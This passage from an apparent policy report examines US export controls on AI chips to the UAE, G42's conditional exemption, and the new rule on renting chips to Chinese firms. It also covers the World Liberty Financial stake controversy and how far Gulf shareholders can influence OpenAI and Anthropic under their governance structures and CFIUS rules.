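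BIS has not explained what it means by a US company. According to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026), export-control experts had never seen such a condition and did not know whether to take it seriously. To meet it, G42 might register in an American state, sell a majority to American investors, or put its most sensitive business under a separate American-controlled board. Elsewhere in its chip rules, BIS determines a company's nationality by where the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. If BIS used that test here, registering in Delaware would not make G42 a US company. Selling 51% to a group of American funds might not either, if G42 stayed in Abu Dhabi and no single American company became its parent.

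Selling control of G42 to one of the eight approved companies would be simpler, because their subsidiaries are already exempt, with no end date. Microsoft is the obvious candidate because it already has G42 shares and a board seat, though nobody has reported that it wants control. Bloomberg reported in September that G42 had discussed selling a majority stake to American companies, but it named no buyer, and the talks had not produced a deal.

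G42 sells governments in the Middle East and Africa "sovereign AI", meaning computing power over which they keep legal control. American ownership would hurt this business because US courts can order an American company to hand over data wherever it is stored. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American ownership "would fatally compromise the core pitch".

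G42 can also ask for more time. The Commerce Secretary, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser, has 30 days to decide on an application, and BIS has five more days to report the answer. To be sure of an answer by 6 April, G42 would need to apply by about 2 March. Park expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep its present status rather than restructure the company.

EnterpriseAM offers three explanations for the clause. Washington may want a way out if technology leaks to China, leverage in talks over the $1.4tn pledge, or a share of G42 for itself. The second explanation fits the record best. Chips had followed investment plans in October 2025, and nine months is very little time to sell most of a large company but enough to see whether promised money is arriving. The UAE has some leverage too, since Microsoft and the American investment firm Silver Lake both own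 part of G42 and would lose if G42's chip supply stopped.

Stargate UAE might not be affected much if the exemption lapsed. The rule does not require G42 to give up chips it already has. The remaining 800 MW of the cluster will need perhaps 400,000 more, most of them probably after April, but OpenAI and Oracle could import those under their own exemptions. Oracle already owns the chips at Abilene. But G42 would lose its ownership of the most valuable part of the site, and Abu Dhabi would lose much of what it wanted from the project.

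### Saudi Arabia's narrower access

Saudi Arabia's Humain and the UAE's G42 received the same approval on the same day in November 2025, but by the following summer Humain's access was much narrower. Park told EnterpriseAM that Humain has a licence that the US government can revoke for a particular product or user, and that it "may be ephemeral", while the UAE has a status written into the regulations.

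Park gives several possible reasons why the UAE has a rule and Saudi Arabia does not. The United States made the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, a title that only India shares, while Saudi Arabia is a Major Non-NATO Ally. BIS also keeps an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities to stop smuggling, and it is unclear whether Saudi Arabia has a similar arrangement. The Saudi AI agreement came six months after the Emirati one, which took 14 months to become a rule, so a Saudi rule may simply come later, though Park puts little weight on timing. The UAE's help in the war with Iran, which BIS cites, is another possible reason.

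Ties to China explain less of the difference between Saudi and Emirati access to American chips. Huawei has run a cloud service in Saudi Arabia since 2023, but members of Congress have raised concerns about both countries, and Abu Dhabi's funds still invest in China.

Qatar's access to chips is harder to explain by defence ties. It has the same alliance status as Saudi Arabia, but under its November 2026 agreement with Washington, its national AI company alone can expect up to 100,000 chips, nearly three times the number approved for Saudi Arabia's Humain. Qatar's large economic pledge to the United States may have helped.

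G42's status is closer to a licence than that of the other approved buyers in the UAE, because its exemption expires on a fixed date unless BIS acts. Humain's licence gives Washington a similar chance to reconsider. BIS issued the July rule without asking for public comment and put it into force at once, relying on a legal exemption that covers export controls, and it could withdraw the UAE's privileges in the same way. The status spares Emirati ministries from asking permission for each purchase, but they could still lose it if Washington changes its policy.

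### Renting chips to Chinese companies

Before November 2026, a Chinese company could not buy advanced American chips for a data centre in the Gulf without a licence, but whether it could rent them was much less clear. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that providing computing capacity "would not be subject to" the export rules because nothing was shipped to the customer. BIS now maintains that its older rules already covered a data centre where a Chinese company rented more than half the computing power.

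BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, directly restricts renting access to chips. A seller needs a licence if it knows the chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a large amount of computing to companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS decides applications case by case. It exempts systems that only rank or recommend products and content, such as those of online shops and social networks.

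BIS defines a large amount as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, its score for a chip's computing power. That equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi has room for about 100,000 newer and faster chips, so an operator would exceed that threshold by renting well under 1% of them to Chinese customers.

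It is not entirely clear how to count computing rented to several customers. Suppose a site rents 500 H100s to one Chinese company and 300 to another. WilmerHale's account adds the two, for a total of 12.8 million, which requires a licence. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the limit as applying to computing for "a" restricted company, which could leave both below it. Adding them is the more cautious approach for an operator.

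No data centre in the Gulf has reported losing a customer to the rule, which is barely two weeks old. G42's exemption does not cover the new control, because BIS put the control in Part 744, which the approved list does not override. The control also applies to data centres that American companies run, so Microsoft and Oracle must follow it in Abu Dhabi.

The rule will first affect operators through paperwork. A seller must obtain evidence that the data centre checks who owns and controls its customers. If the operator cannot or will not provide it, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use. The checks must also go beyond the direct customer, since an Emirati start-up that rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company counts as a route to that company. This is a considerable burden in a trading centre like the UAE, where firms from all over the world set up subsidiaries.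 Katten's list of restricted countries also includes Iran, Iraq, Lebanon and Libya, which are in the region G42 hopes to serve, although few customers there would need 750 chips.

The rules also cover chips that are already installed. If an operator starts renting them to Chinese companies above the limit, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs its permission. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that sellers must now warn buyers about this. Data centres that were already above the limit must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face restrictions on future exports. The UAE has reportedly considered splitting the Abu Dhabi campus into smaller sites because of the war, but this would not avoid the limit, since BIS counts sites that work together as one.

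The Emirati government also has a strong reason to police its data centres itself. BIS warns that it may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower place in the export-control system. A single careless operator could therefore put the UAE's A:5 listing at risk, along with its ministries' access to military goods.

The same rule removed the AI Diffusion Rule from the regulations, so the UAE licence requirement needed a new legal basis. Covington had pointed out that BIS's July requirement for the most powerful chips rested on the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, which BIS had stopped enforcing elsewhere but had not yet repealed. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the November rule includes a separate licence requirement for the UAE, with the same exception for approved buyers.

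WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal power to regulate the renting of chips. BIS supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have granted this power explicitly, but Congress has not passed it. A court might therefore strike down part of the control. G42 would gain little from such a ruling before April, because Washington could still decline to renew an exemption for a company that rented chips to Chinese customers.

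## The dispute over the American bargain with the UAE

The dispute over the Gulf deals intensified after July 2026, when a US rule let G42 import AI chips without a licence and dropped many of the deals' conditions. Few of the critics want to exclude the UAE, and the dispute is mostly about what those conditions should be. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) recommended building secure data centres with the UAE and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards so that neither overtakes the United States in compute.

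### The case for the deals

Supporters of the bargain assume that the Gulf states will build AI data centres with or without American technology. The Council on Foreign Relations framed the question as whether they will use American or Chinese technology, and on what terms. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, called the decision to sell chips to the UAE a turning point in making American technology the "dominant standard" (Combs, 2026, *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'*).

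That standard could spread beyond the Gulf. *If Compute is the New Oil*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, points to a $1bn Emirati commitment to AI in Africa and a similar deal led by G42 in Vietnam. Emirati money would bring American technology to regions where China has had the advantage.

American companies also gain a market. Microsoft (2025) plans to spend $15.2bn in the UAE between 2023 and 2029, and estimates that 59.4% of the population uses generative AI, the highest share in the world. Microsoft has an interest in presenting the market as large, but it is committing its own money. The UAE has also promised to invest in American data centres.

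Supporters also expect the bargain to give the United States lasting leverage. War on the Rocks, a defence publication, describes data centres and chip access as tools for aligning Gulf partners with American security preferences and crowding out Chinese platforms. The best evidence for this leverage is that American pressure led G42 to give up its Chinese hardware before Microsoft invested in 2024. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute goes further and proposes that Washington designate the Gulf states as trusted AI allies. Their investments would then pass more quickly through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases for security risks.

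### The case against

Just Security argues that Washington gave away control over compute, which may be one of its most valuable assets in the coming years, and asked for very little in return. The UAE made no new security commitments and offered no visible concessions on its ties to China or Russia. The main exception was a reported promise to make G42 an American company.

Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) explain in *The Compute Coalition*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, another Washington think tank, that a government gains a good deal from hosting the machines. It can tax and inspect them, make the operators work with local partners, and claim a say in international rules. Two people who wrote the Just Security article also worked on this paper, so the two sources are not independent.

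Critics' deeper worry is that advanced AI could strengthen authoritarian governments. Such governments have usually needed skilled workers, who may demand political rights, and strong armies, which may turn on them. AI could reduce their need for both and make surveillance cheaper. CSIS notes that police in Abu Dhabi and Dubai already use AI systems called Falcon Eye and Oyoon to analyse faces and behaviour across thousands of cameras, in a country that severely punishes political dissent. Those systems predate the chip deals, so the deals would add capacity to surveillance the state already conducts.

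G42 may struggle to use that capacity to build its own frontier models. Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15% of the UAE's AI specialists were educated there, compared with nearly 70% in the United States, and the war makes foreign specialists harder to keep.

### How much compute goes to the Gulf

The United States held about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI compute in 2025, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, and the Gulf deals have hardly changed that. The five largest AI data centres by power on Epoch AI's list are all American, with a combined capacity of 4.4 GW. The first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi will be less than a third of the capacity of the smallest of the five.

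Measured by computing power, the first phase in Abu Dhabi would equal roughly 1% of the world total at the end of March 2026. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* estimates that total at the equivalent of 20.2 million Nvidia H100 chips. The Abilene site gets about 1,240 H100-equivalents from each megawatt, and at that rate the first phase would hold about 250,000. G42 had received even less. According to Just Security, only a "first batch" of its 35,000 approved chips had arrived before the July rule.

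The critics worry about future exports, because the July rule does not limit quantity. The reported allowance from 2025, 500,000 chips a year, would equal about 6% of the March 2026 total each year. The full 5 GW campus would account for roughly 5% to 10% of the world's AI data centre capacity in 2030, depending on the forecast. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) projects about 48 GW worldwide, 73% of it in the United States, while Epoch AI expects more than 100 GW. The lower forecast ranks the United Kingdom third, with 1.4 GW, which implies that the UAE would have built only a fraction of its campus by then.

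Whether sending chips to Abu Dhabi reduces American computing capacity depends on whether chips or power are scarcer. If chips are scarcer, every one sent abroad leaves an American site short. But Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said that his company's biggest problem is power. In that case, Abu Dhabi can use chips that would otherwise wait for an American grid connection. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a year's delay costs a 100 MW data centre about $550m over its life, more than it would lose if its electricity price doubled. That supports building wherever power is available soonest, but the argument for the UAE is weaker now that the war has slowed construction there.

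### Diversion, and what an inspector can find

Sacks and other officials say that smuggling is impractical because the newest machines are so big. At Davos in January 2026, Sacks called them "easy to inspect and validate", according to The National (2026). Kratsios made the same argument in August 2025, noting that the racks weigh tonnes.

In March 2026 the Justice Department charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two others with trying to divert American AI chips to China. Prosecutors allege that "massive quantities" of servers reached China. If they are right, the size of the servers doesn't prevent diversion when someone in the supply chain is helping. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company it had investigated for suspected smuggling, and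 six other Southeast Asian firms to its Entity List of restricted companies.

Politico's *Staff warned of major security risks from giving UAE new tech access* reported, citing three former officials and two other people, that the administration had ignored warnings from career staff at the Commerce Department. According to Mail.ru's Russian summary of the report, the staff advised in 2025 against loosening controls on the UAE because doing so could make it easier for China to obtain secret American technology. They also warned that G42 relied on insecure systems that outsiders could reach. Mail.ru reports that G42 uses Huawei equipment, although the usual account is that G42 gave up Huawei in 2024. The outlet also calls the UAE the main channel for leaks of sensitive American technology in the Middle East.

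In an August letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, added that the UAE is the only country in group A:5 that belongs to none of the international export-control regimes (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She also quoted a Wall Street Journal report that American agencies had intercepted communications showing that China aimed to use G42 to steal technology. These warnings are serious, but they concern intentions and weak security, and none documents a shipment of AI chips from G42 to China.

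Sacks argued that the worry could be dismissed altogether because Iran would not be bombing the UAE's data centres if they served China. This is a poor inference. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they hit an Amazon site in Bahrain because it helped the American military, and a site can help the military while Chinese spies copy files from it.

An inspection can detect missing hardware. The first phase in Abu Dhabi would fill about 1,400 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, which a few people could count in a day. Older chips are harder to track, and Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that the H100 and H200 are small enough to smuggle. Inspectors are also scarce. The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department’s National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026) reported, days after the July rule, that the head of BIS had called the bureau's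 enforcement understaffed.

Counting racks would not show who uses them. Chinese companies have already used shell firms to rent American chips from cloud providers in Southeast Asia. Just Security objected in July that the new rule had removed the limits on such access in the UAE, because BIS had written those limits into licences that no longer applied. The November rule on renting restored a limit for large customers.

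Model weights are the hardest to protect, because a thief can copy them without removing anything. Keeping training runs in America would not eliminate the risk, since a data centre abroad would still need a copy of a model's weights to answer users' questions. Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy points out that technology can leak even if the host does not intend it, because advanced AI in the Gulf will attract foreign spies. Brookings adds that a host government may have the legal power to make companies disclose data.

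In response, Microsoft points to a binding agreement it made with G42 in 2024, after consulting both governments. The agreement covers cybersecurity, physical security, export controls and checks on customers, and Microsoft says it meets or exceeds American standards. But outsiders have had trouble checking such assurances. In 2024 the UAE's ambassador stopped House committee staff from meeting G42, according to a committee spokesperson cited in *UAE blocks meetings between AI firm G42 and U.S. congressional staffers*.

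Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had also approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, 25 times the number it approved for G42 in 2025. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted its H200 shipments. The H200 is weaker than the chips G42 is buying, so diversion of the newest chips from the Gulf would still matter. But the approvals make it hard for the administration to defend the UAE deal as a way of keeping American chips out of Chinese hands.

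### Who could switch off whom

The United States can stop sending chips, and American labs can stop updating the models that run in Abu Dhabi. These measures would work slowly, because installed machines would keep running and their models would fall behind over months. The UAE could cut the power to a data centre in minutes, but it would probably do so only once, because it would then lose its tenants and its supply of chips.

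China couldn't replace that supply soon. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that China's output of AI chips in 2025, measured by computing power, was between 1% and 4% of America's, and expect it to be no higher than 2% in 2026. On those numbers, only the United States could equip a 5 GW campus this decade. This gives Washington a strong bargaining position, but it also weakens the supporters' claim that China would fill the gap if America held back.

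For everyday government services, the Chinese alternative is more realistic. According to Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*, TAMM, Abu Dhabi's platform for licences, health care and other public services, relies on the Chinese company Tencent's cloud. CSIS describes TAMM's AI version as a joint project of G42, Microsoft and OpenAI. Both accounts can be true, in which case buying American chips has not stopped even Abu Dhabi's own government from using Chinese technology. Lawfare suggested making the government's switch away from Chinese technology a condition of the deals.

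The UAE's leverage depends on how much American companies come to need its sites. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare a country that hosts AI data centres to a member of OPEC. They think even a single-digit percentage of world supply would be enough to do real harm, if the host could credibly threaten to take it offline. The first phase is too small for that. It is about a quarter of the size of Abilene, and losing it would hurt OpenAI's customers in the region without stopping the company. The full campus would be within the range they describe. Brookings worries most about concentrated training clusters, which are slow and costly to rebuild elsewhere.

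Soliman, who favours the deals, told EnterpriseAM that there is "a genuine lock-in effect" between American cloud companies and the Gulf, which he expects to survive a change of power in Washington. He also expects open-source models and the Gulf's own energy and capital to give it more autonomy, until no outside power can fully control its access. If he is right on both counts, American leverage is greatest now and will shrink as the campus grows, which supports the critics' case for setting conditions early.

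### Building within range of Iran

The Iranian strikes showed that the Gulf's data centres were targets. Soliman still sees no reason to stop building and cites Ukraine, which has kept its computing running under Russian attack. But OpenAI, unlike Ukraine, can choose where to build.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that, before the war, a data centre in the UAE was worth about 3.5% more over its life than one in the United States. On the wartime assumptions that Just Security also used, it was worth 1.7% less, and in a prolonged war 7.8% less. Even the prolonged-war case assumes that war insurance costs 1% of the capital invested per year. The paper also cites an estimate of $5m for $100m of cover after the fighting began, five times that rate. At 5%, fully insuring a one-gigawatt data centre worth $47bn would cost over $2bn a year, more than its electricity. The rate has probably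 fallen since, and few owners would insure everything, but the model's war scenarios still seem to understate the cost of insurance.

Data centres also depend on cables. According to CSIS, cuts to four undersea cables in the Red Sea in 2024 disrupted about a quarter of internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East. Similar cuts might leave a customer in Europe without a service hosted in Abu Dhabi, even if no missile had hit the data centre.

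The bargain may do the United States more strategic than commercial harm. Washington spent heavily to bring chipmaking home from Taiwan, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues see no sense in moving the next critical technology to another dangerous region. CSIS expects the data centres to tie the United States to the Gulf more closely than its official strategy allows for. Gulf rulers hoping for American protection would welcome that, and the bargain's supporters in Washington seldom count it as a drawback.

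### The World Liberty Financial stake

A private deal has made it harder to judge Washington's motives. On 16 January 2025, four days before Donald Trump's second inauguration, an Abu Dhabi company called Aryam Investment 1 agreed to pay $500m for 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency firm that the Trump and Witkoff families had founded. Steve Witkoff is the president's Middle East envoy. Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs G42 and MGX, backed the buyer, and the president's son Eric signed for the sellers.

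The Wall Street Journal revealed the deal a year later, and Jaramillo (2026) summarised its report for CNN in *UAE-linked firm bought major stake in Trump family crypto company*. About $187m went up front to Trump family entities and at least $31m to Witkoff family entities. Two senior officers of Tahnoon's companies joined the board.

MGX paid for its $2bn stake in the exchange Binance with USD1, World Liberty's stablecoin, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to redeem for a dollar. The issuer usually invests the dollars it receives and keeps the interest, which at an illustrative 4% would be $80m a year on $2bn.

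| Date | Emirati deal | Decision in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Aryam agrees to buy 49% of World Liberty | None |
| Early 2025 | MGX invests $2bn in Binance, to be paid in USD1 | None |
| May 2025 | Abu Dhabi agrees to match investment in its campus | Chip framework, and $1.4bn of arms sales |
| September to November 2025 | None reported | Chip licences for Microsoft and others, then G42 |
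| January 2026 | MGX buys part of TikTok's American business | None |
| July 2026 | None reported | G42 and the Emirati government need no licence for chips |

World Liberty confirmed the investment to CNN. According to Hindustan Times, the president reported $263m of income from the sale in his financial disclosure for 2025. That is more than the up-front payment, so it probably includes a later instalment. American regulators approved a World Liberty bank only after Tahnoon's company had agreed not to interfere in running it, according to Minval Politika's summary of a later Wall Street Journal report.

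The parties deny that the deal was connected with chips. World Liberty's spokesman, David Wachsman, called the idea "100% false" and said that neither Trump nor Witkoff took part in the transaction. The Defiant reported that Trump has said he did not know of the deal when it was signed. The White House says that Trump's children manage his assets in a trust, and that Witkoff has sold his interest in World Liberty and takes no part in official matters that affect his finances. But Fortune (2025) reported in October that Witkoff still held World Liberty tokens and shares in an affiliate, months after Washington agreed to the chip framework.

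Nobody has published evidence that the UAE got the chips in exchange for the money. A New York Times investigation in September 2025 found no explicit exchange of favours, according to CryptoSlate's *Democratic Senators demand probe of Trump officials over WLFI UAE deal*. That finding gives the deal's defenders little support, because the 49% stake did not become public until four months later.

The timing alone proves little, since each decision has other explanations. The UAE had lobbied for chips under President Biden. Saudi Arabia's Humain, which had no reported stake in World Liberty, received the same approval as G42 on the same day in November 2025. The UAE's help in the war came just before the July rule. But the administration overrode its own staff to make that rule, which it might have done to reward a wartime ally or to please a business partner of the president's family. Influence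 would not require a bargain, because officials can favour such a partner without being asked.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that he had not discussed chips for the UAE with Trump's relatives or World Liberty's executives. He did not answer when asked whether Lutnick had, according to a letter that Rep. Kamlager-Dove's office (2026) published. Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, asked Lutnick the same question in writing in August. They also asked whether the White House had requested the UAE's upgrade, and they requested the staff memoranda behind it.

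### The inquiries promised for 2027

In June 2026 Warren and four other senior Democratic senators urged the Republican chairmen of five committees and subcommittees to hold hearings on the stake, in a letter that the Senate Banking Committee published. Democrats could not force hearings because Republicans controlled the agenda. In November Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so from January 2027 they will chair the committees and can subpoena witnesses and documents.

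James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, said on 25 November that investigations, depositions and subpoenas could reveal more about the World Liberty agreement, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026). The committees have not yet used their new powers to open formal inquiries, and they will also have much else to investigate, including Nvidia's sales to China and Lutnick's handling of Megaspeed.

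Subpoenas could reach World Liberty's contracts and payment records, which are in the United States. They could also reach the messages between BIS and the White House about the July rule, though the White House may resist handing them over. Sheikh Tahnoon's records in Abu Dhabi are probably beyond their reach. An inquiry might therefore establish who in Washington knew of the stake, and when, without establishing what the buyer expected in return.

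In October J. Benjamin Greenberg sued Trump and World Liberty on behalf of Circle, a rival stablecoin issuer in which he owns shares. He argues that the $500m stake and MGX's use of USD1 violated the Constitution's Foreign Emoluments Clause, which bars federal officials from accepting payments from foreign states without Congress's consent. Circle says it had no part in the lawsuit.

G42's exemption expires on 6 April 2027, about three months after the new committees begin work. Lutnick may have to decide whether to renew it while Congress questions him about why he granted it.

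## What a foreign state's shares mean for control of a lab

Democrats in Congress want to know what Emirati money bought in Washington. Its effect on a lab is a little easier to study, because company charters and federal regulations set out what a shareholder may do. Under those rules, a fund with less than 5% of a lab can do very little, and no Gulf fund has 5% or more of Anthropic. A small shareholder's influence is more likely to come from money it might invest later, and from customers and sites that its government controls.

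### Six channels of influence

| Channel | How it works | What a Gulf fund with under 5% has |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Shareholders elect directors and approve mergers | A few, too few to decide anything alone |
| Board seats | Directors hire the chief executive and approve big decisions; observers attend without voting | None reported |
| Information | A contract entitles the investor to accounts, forecasts or technical briefings | Probably financial reports while the lab is private |
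| Vetoes | A contract or special share lets the investor block certain decisions | None reported |
| Further money | The lab expects the investor to join its next round | Yes |
| A market or a site | The investor's government controls contracts, land and power | Yes for the UAE, mainly over OpenAI |

The contracts between the funds and the labs are private, so the entries on information and vetoes are partly guesses based on what such deals usually include.

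A foreign investor with a small stake can control a company if the contract gives it enough power. The US regulations on foreign investment, which CustomsMobile reproduces, give examples. A foreign fund with 7% of a company controls it if the fund can also terminate the company's significant contracts. A buyer with 9% controls it if the buyer can veto the dismissal of senior executives. But a buyer with 13%, one of seven board seats and the usual protections for small shareholders, such as the right to buy enough new shares to avoid dilution, does not control the company.

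Votes alone give a shareholder especially little control at Anthropic. The founders' Class F share leaves all the ordinary Class A shares together with only 49.9% of the votes on general matters, so the founders can decide those matters alone. If MGX's shares are Class A, its reported gain implies that it held about 3% of that class before the listing, which would give it about 1.5% of the votes. Amazon and Google own far more of the company, but thezvi notes that they get non-voting Class N shares, which turn back into Class A when sold. MGX may therefore have more votes than either of them.

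The prospect of further money matters more. In the October talks, Emirati funds might have supplied up to a third of OpenAI's next round, and a company that hopes to sell shares to those funds again next year has a reason not to offend them. Anthropic is in a stronger position. It had $131bn in hand before its listing, and it has more than 300 investors, according to a PitchBook count cited in Singh's *Anthropic's $1.33 trillion IPO puts early investors in line for gains*. Anyone can now buy its shares on the Nasdaq, so no single fund can block its fundraising.

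A government's power over a lab as its customer or host does not depend on owning shares. The Emirati government would keep this influence over OpenAI even if MGX sold its entire stake in the company. Abu Dhabi is committing $3.5bn to become the first "AI-native government" by the end of 2027, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (2026), and OpenAI already has agreements with Abu Dhabi government bodies. OpenAI will also be the main user of the first cluster on the Abu Dhabi campus.

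### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Each has a separate body that chooses directors and exists to protect that purpose.

At OpenAI that body is the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit organisation from which the company grew. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the Foundation kept about a quarter of the shares and the power to appoint and remove every director of the business. An outside investor could therefore own more of OpenAI than the Foundation does and still have no power to elect directors. In negotiations before the reorganisation, the attorneys general of Delaware and California also obtained commitments that the directors must consider only the mission on safety and security questions, and that a Foundation committee can stop the release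 of a model.

The arrangement has weaknesses. The two boards largely overlapped when it began, so in practice the Foundation's check on the business depended on people checking themselves. OpenAI could also try to renegotiate the agreement. Fortune (2026) quoted a critic who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify it if the structure got in the way of a stock-market listing at a reasonable valuation. Investors who bought at a high price, including MGX, would have most to gain from such a change, though MGX's interest here is the same as any private fund's.

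### Anthropic's Trust and its founders

Anthropic's equivalent is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to the company's own 2023 description, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic amended its charter to create Class T shares, which only the Trust can hold. The Trust has places for five financially independent trustees with backgrounds in fields such as AI safety and national security. Their power to elect directors was to grow as certain dates passed and Anthropic raised certain sums. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) calls this an adjustment to the ordinary public benefit corporation, whose shareholders elect the board.

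As of the 2026 prospectus, the Trust could elect and remove a majority of the board. In 2026 Anthropic announced that the Trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, as a director. The Trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It would have to elect directors willing to do so.

The founders' Class F share decides the election of the remaining directors. Under these rules, Class A shareholders cannot elect any director against the wishes of the Trust and the founders, even if they all vote together. The prospectus, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, warns that this could lead to decisions that conflict with investors' financial interests.

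Sources differ on who could abolish the Trust. In June 2026, before the prospectus was public, Fortune reported that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate it, and called this the main difference from OpenAI. After reading the prospectus, thezvi concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Employees vote on such matters through Class E shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. If thezvi is right, the danger to the Trust comes from inside the company. By Fortune's account, a state fund could have helped terminate the Trust as part of a large coalition of investors, but could not have done so alone.

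The founders' share will lapse once most of them have left. A holder of 3% of Class A would then have 3% of the general votes, double its present share. Anthropic plans to divide the board at that point into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report. Even a hostile shareholder that won every vote would need two annual elections to replace a majority of directors, and would still have to contend with the Trust.

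These defences keep outsiders from outvoting the people who run the labs, but they do not limit what those people do to attract money. Managers, normally with the board's approval, decide whom to approach for capital and where to rent computers, and a fund that cannot elect a director can still make them an attractive offer.

### When Washington reviews a stake

CFIUS, the US committee that screens foreign investment, can examine any deal that could give a foreigner control of an American business. It can also examine smaller stakes in companies that deal in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. For these smaller stakes it needs one of the following:

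- The investor gets access to technical information that is not public.
- It gets a board seat, an observer's seat or the right to nominate a director.
- It gets a say in decisions about the technology, data or infrastructure, other than by voting its shares.

A frontier lab almost certainly falls into this group, if only because of the personal data it collects from its American users. Suppose a state-owned fund buys 2% of a lab in ordinary shares with none of these rights. CFIUS cannot review that deal, but it can if the fund also gets an observer's seat.

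CFIUS does not treat a purchase of 10% or less as a takeover if the buyer's only purpose is passive investment. The buyer must have no rights that amount to control, none of the rights listed above, and no plan to be anything but a passive holder. FindLaw's *§ 31.800.243 Solely for the purpose of passive investment* gives the example of a foreign company that is no longer passive, whatever the size of its stake, because it negotiated the right to appoint one director.

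Most notifications to CFIUS are voluntary, but eCFR's *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations* requires them in two situations, at least 30 days before the deal closes.

Under the filing rule for state investors, the parties must file if a foreign buyer acquires 25% or more of the votes in a company of this sensitive kind and a single foreign state holds 49% or more of the buyer. A quarter of Anthropic at its listing price would cost about $375bn, nearly as much as all the assets Mubadala manages. A buyer would also need half of Anthropic's Class A shares to reach 25% of the votes. The rule will therefore hardly ever apply to an investment in a leading lab.

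For a fund run by a general partner or similar manager, the 49% test in eCFR's *§ 800.244 Substantial interest* applies to ownership of the manager, regardless of who supplied the fund's money. If Abu Dhabi owns at least 49% of the company that manages MGX's fund, the fund counts as state-backed even if foreign pension funds supplied every dollar. Outsiders cannot apply the test to MGX because the split between its partners is not public.

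The parties must also file, even for a very small stake, if the investor gets control or one of the three rights and the company makes critical technology that it could not export to that investor without US authorisation. It is unclear how much of a lab's work counts as critical technology. A BIS rule began to control some model weights in January 2025, but BIS removed it in November 2026.

The UAE's new export status hardly changes this. Parties don't have to file if certain licence exceptions, including Strategic Trade Authorization, would allow the technology to go to the investor. But the July 2026 rule lets only Emirati government agencies and eight American firms use that exception in the UAE, so MGX doesn't benefit from the exception.

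CFIUS can also assess related investors together, and when it judges control it considers whether several buyers belong to the same government. This could matter for Anthropic, because EnterpriseAM lists its backers as including MGX and vehicles linked to Mubadala and to IHC, a conglomerate that Sheikh Tahnoon chairs. Even so, individually passive stakes do not amount to control unless their combined votes or rights are considerable.

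CFIUS keeps its filings confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether MGX notified it of any lab purchase. Mondaq's *Annual Report Shows CFIUS Remains Busy In 2025* lists 18 full notices from Emirati investors in 2025, behind only China and Japan, but does not divide them by industry. CFIUS received 207 full notices in all, and 114 of them went beyond the first 45-day review into a second stage of up to 45 days. It attached conditions in 25 cases.

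Those delays give a fund a practical reason to stay passive. In October OpenAI wanted to close its round before Anthropic's listing, which was weeks away. A fund that asked for an observer's seat might have had to wait three months for clearance, but it could have paid for plain shares at once.

### The fast track

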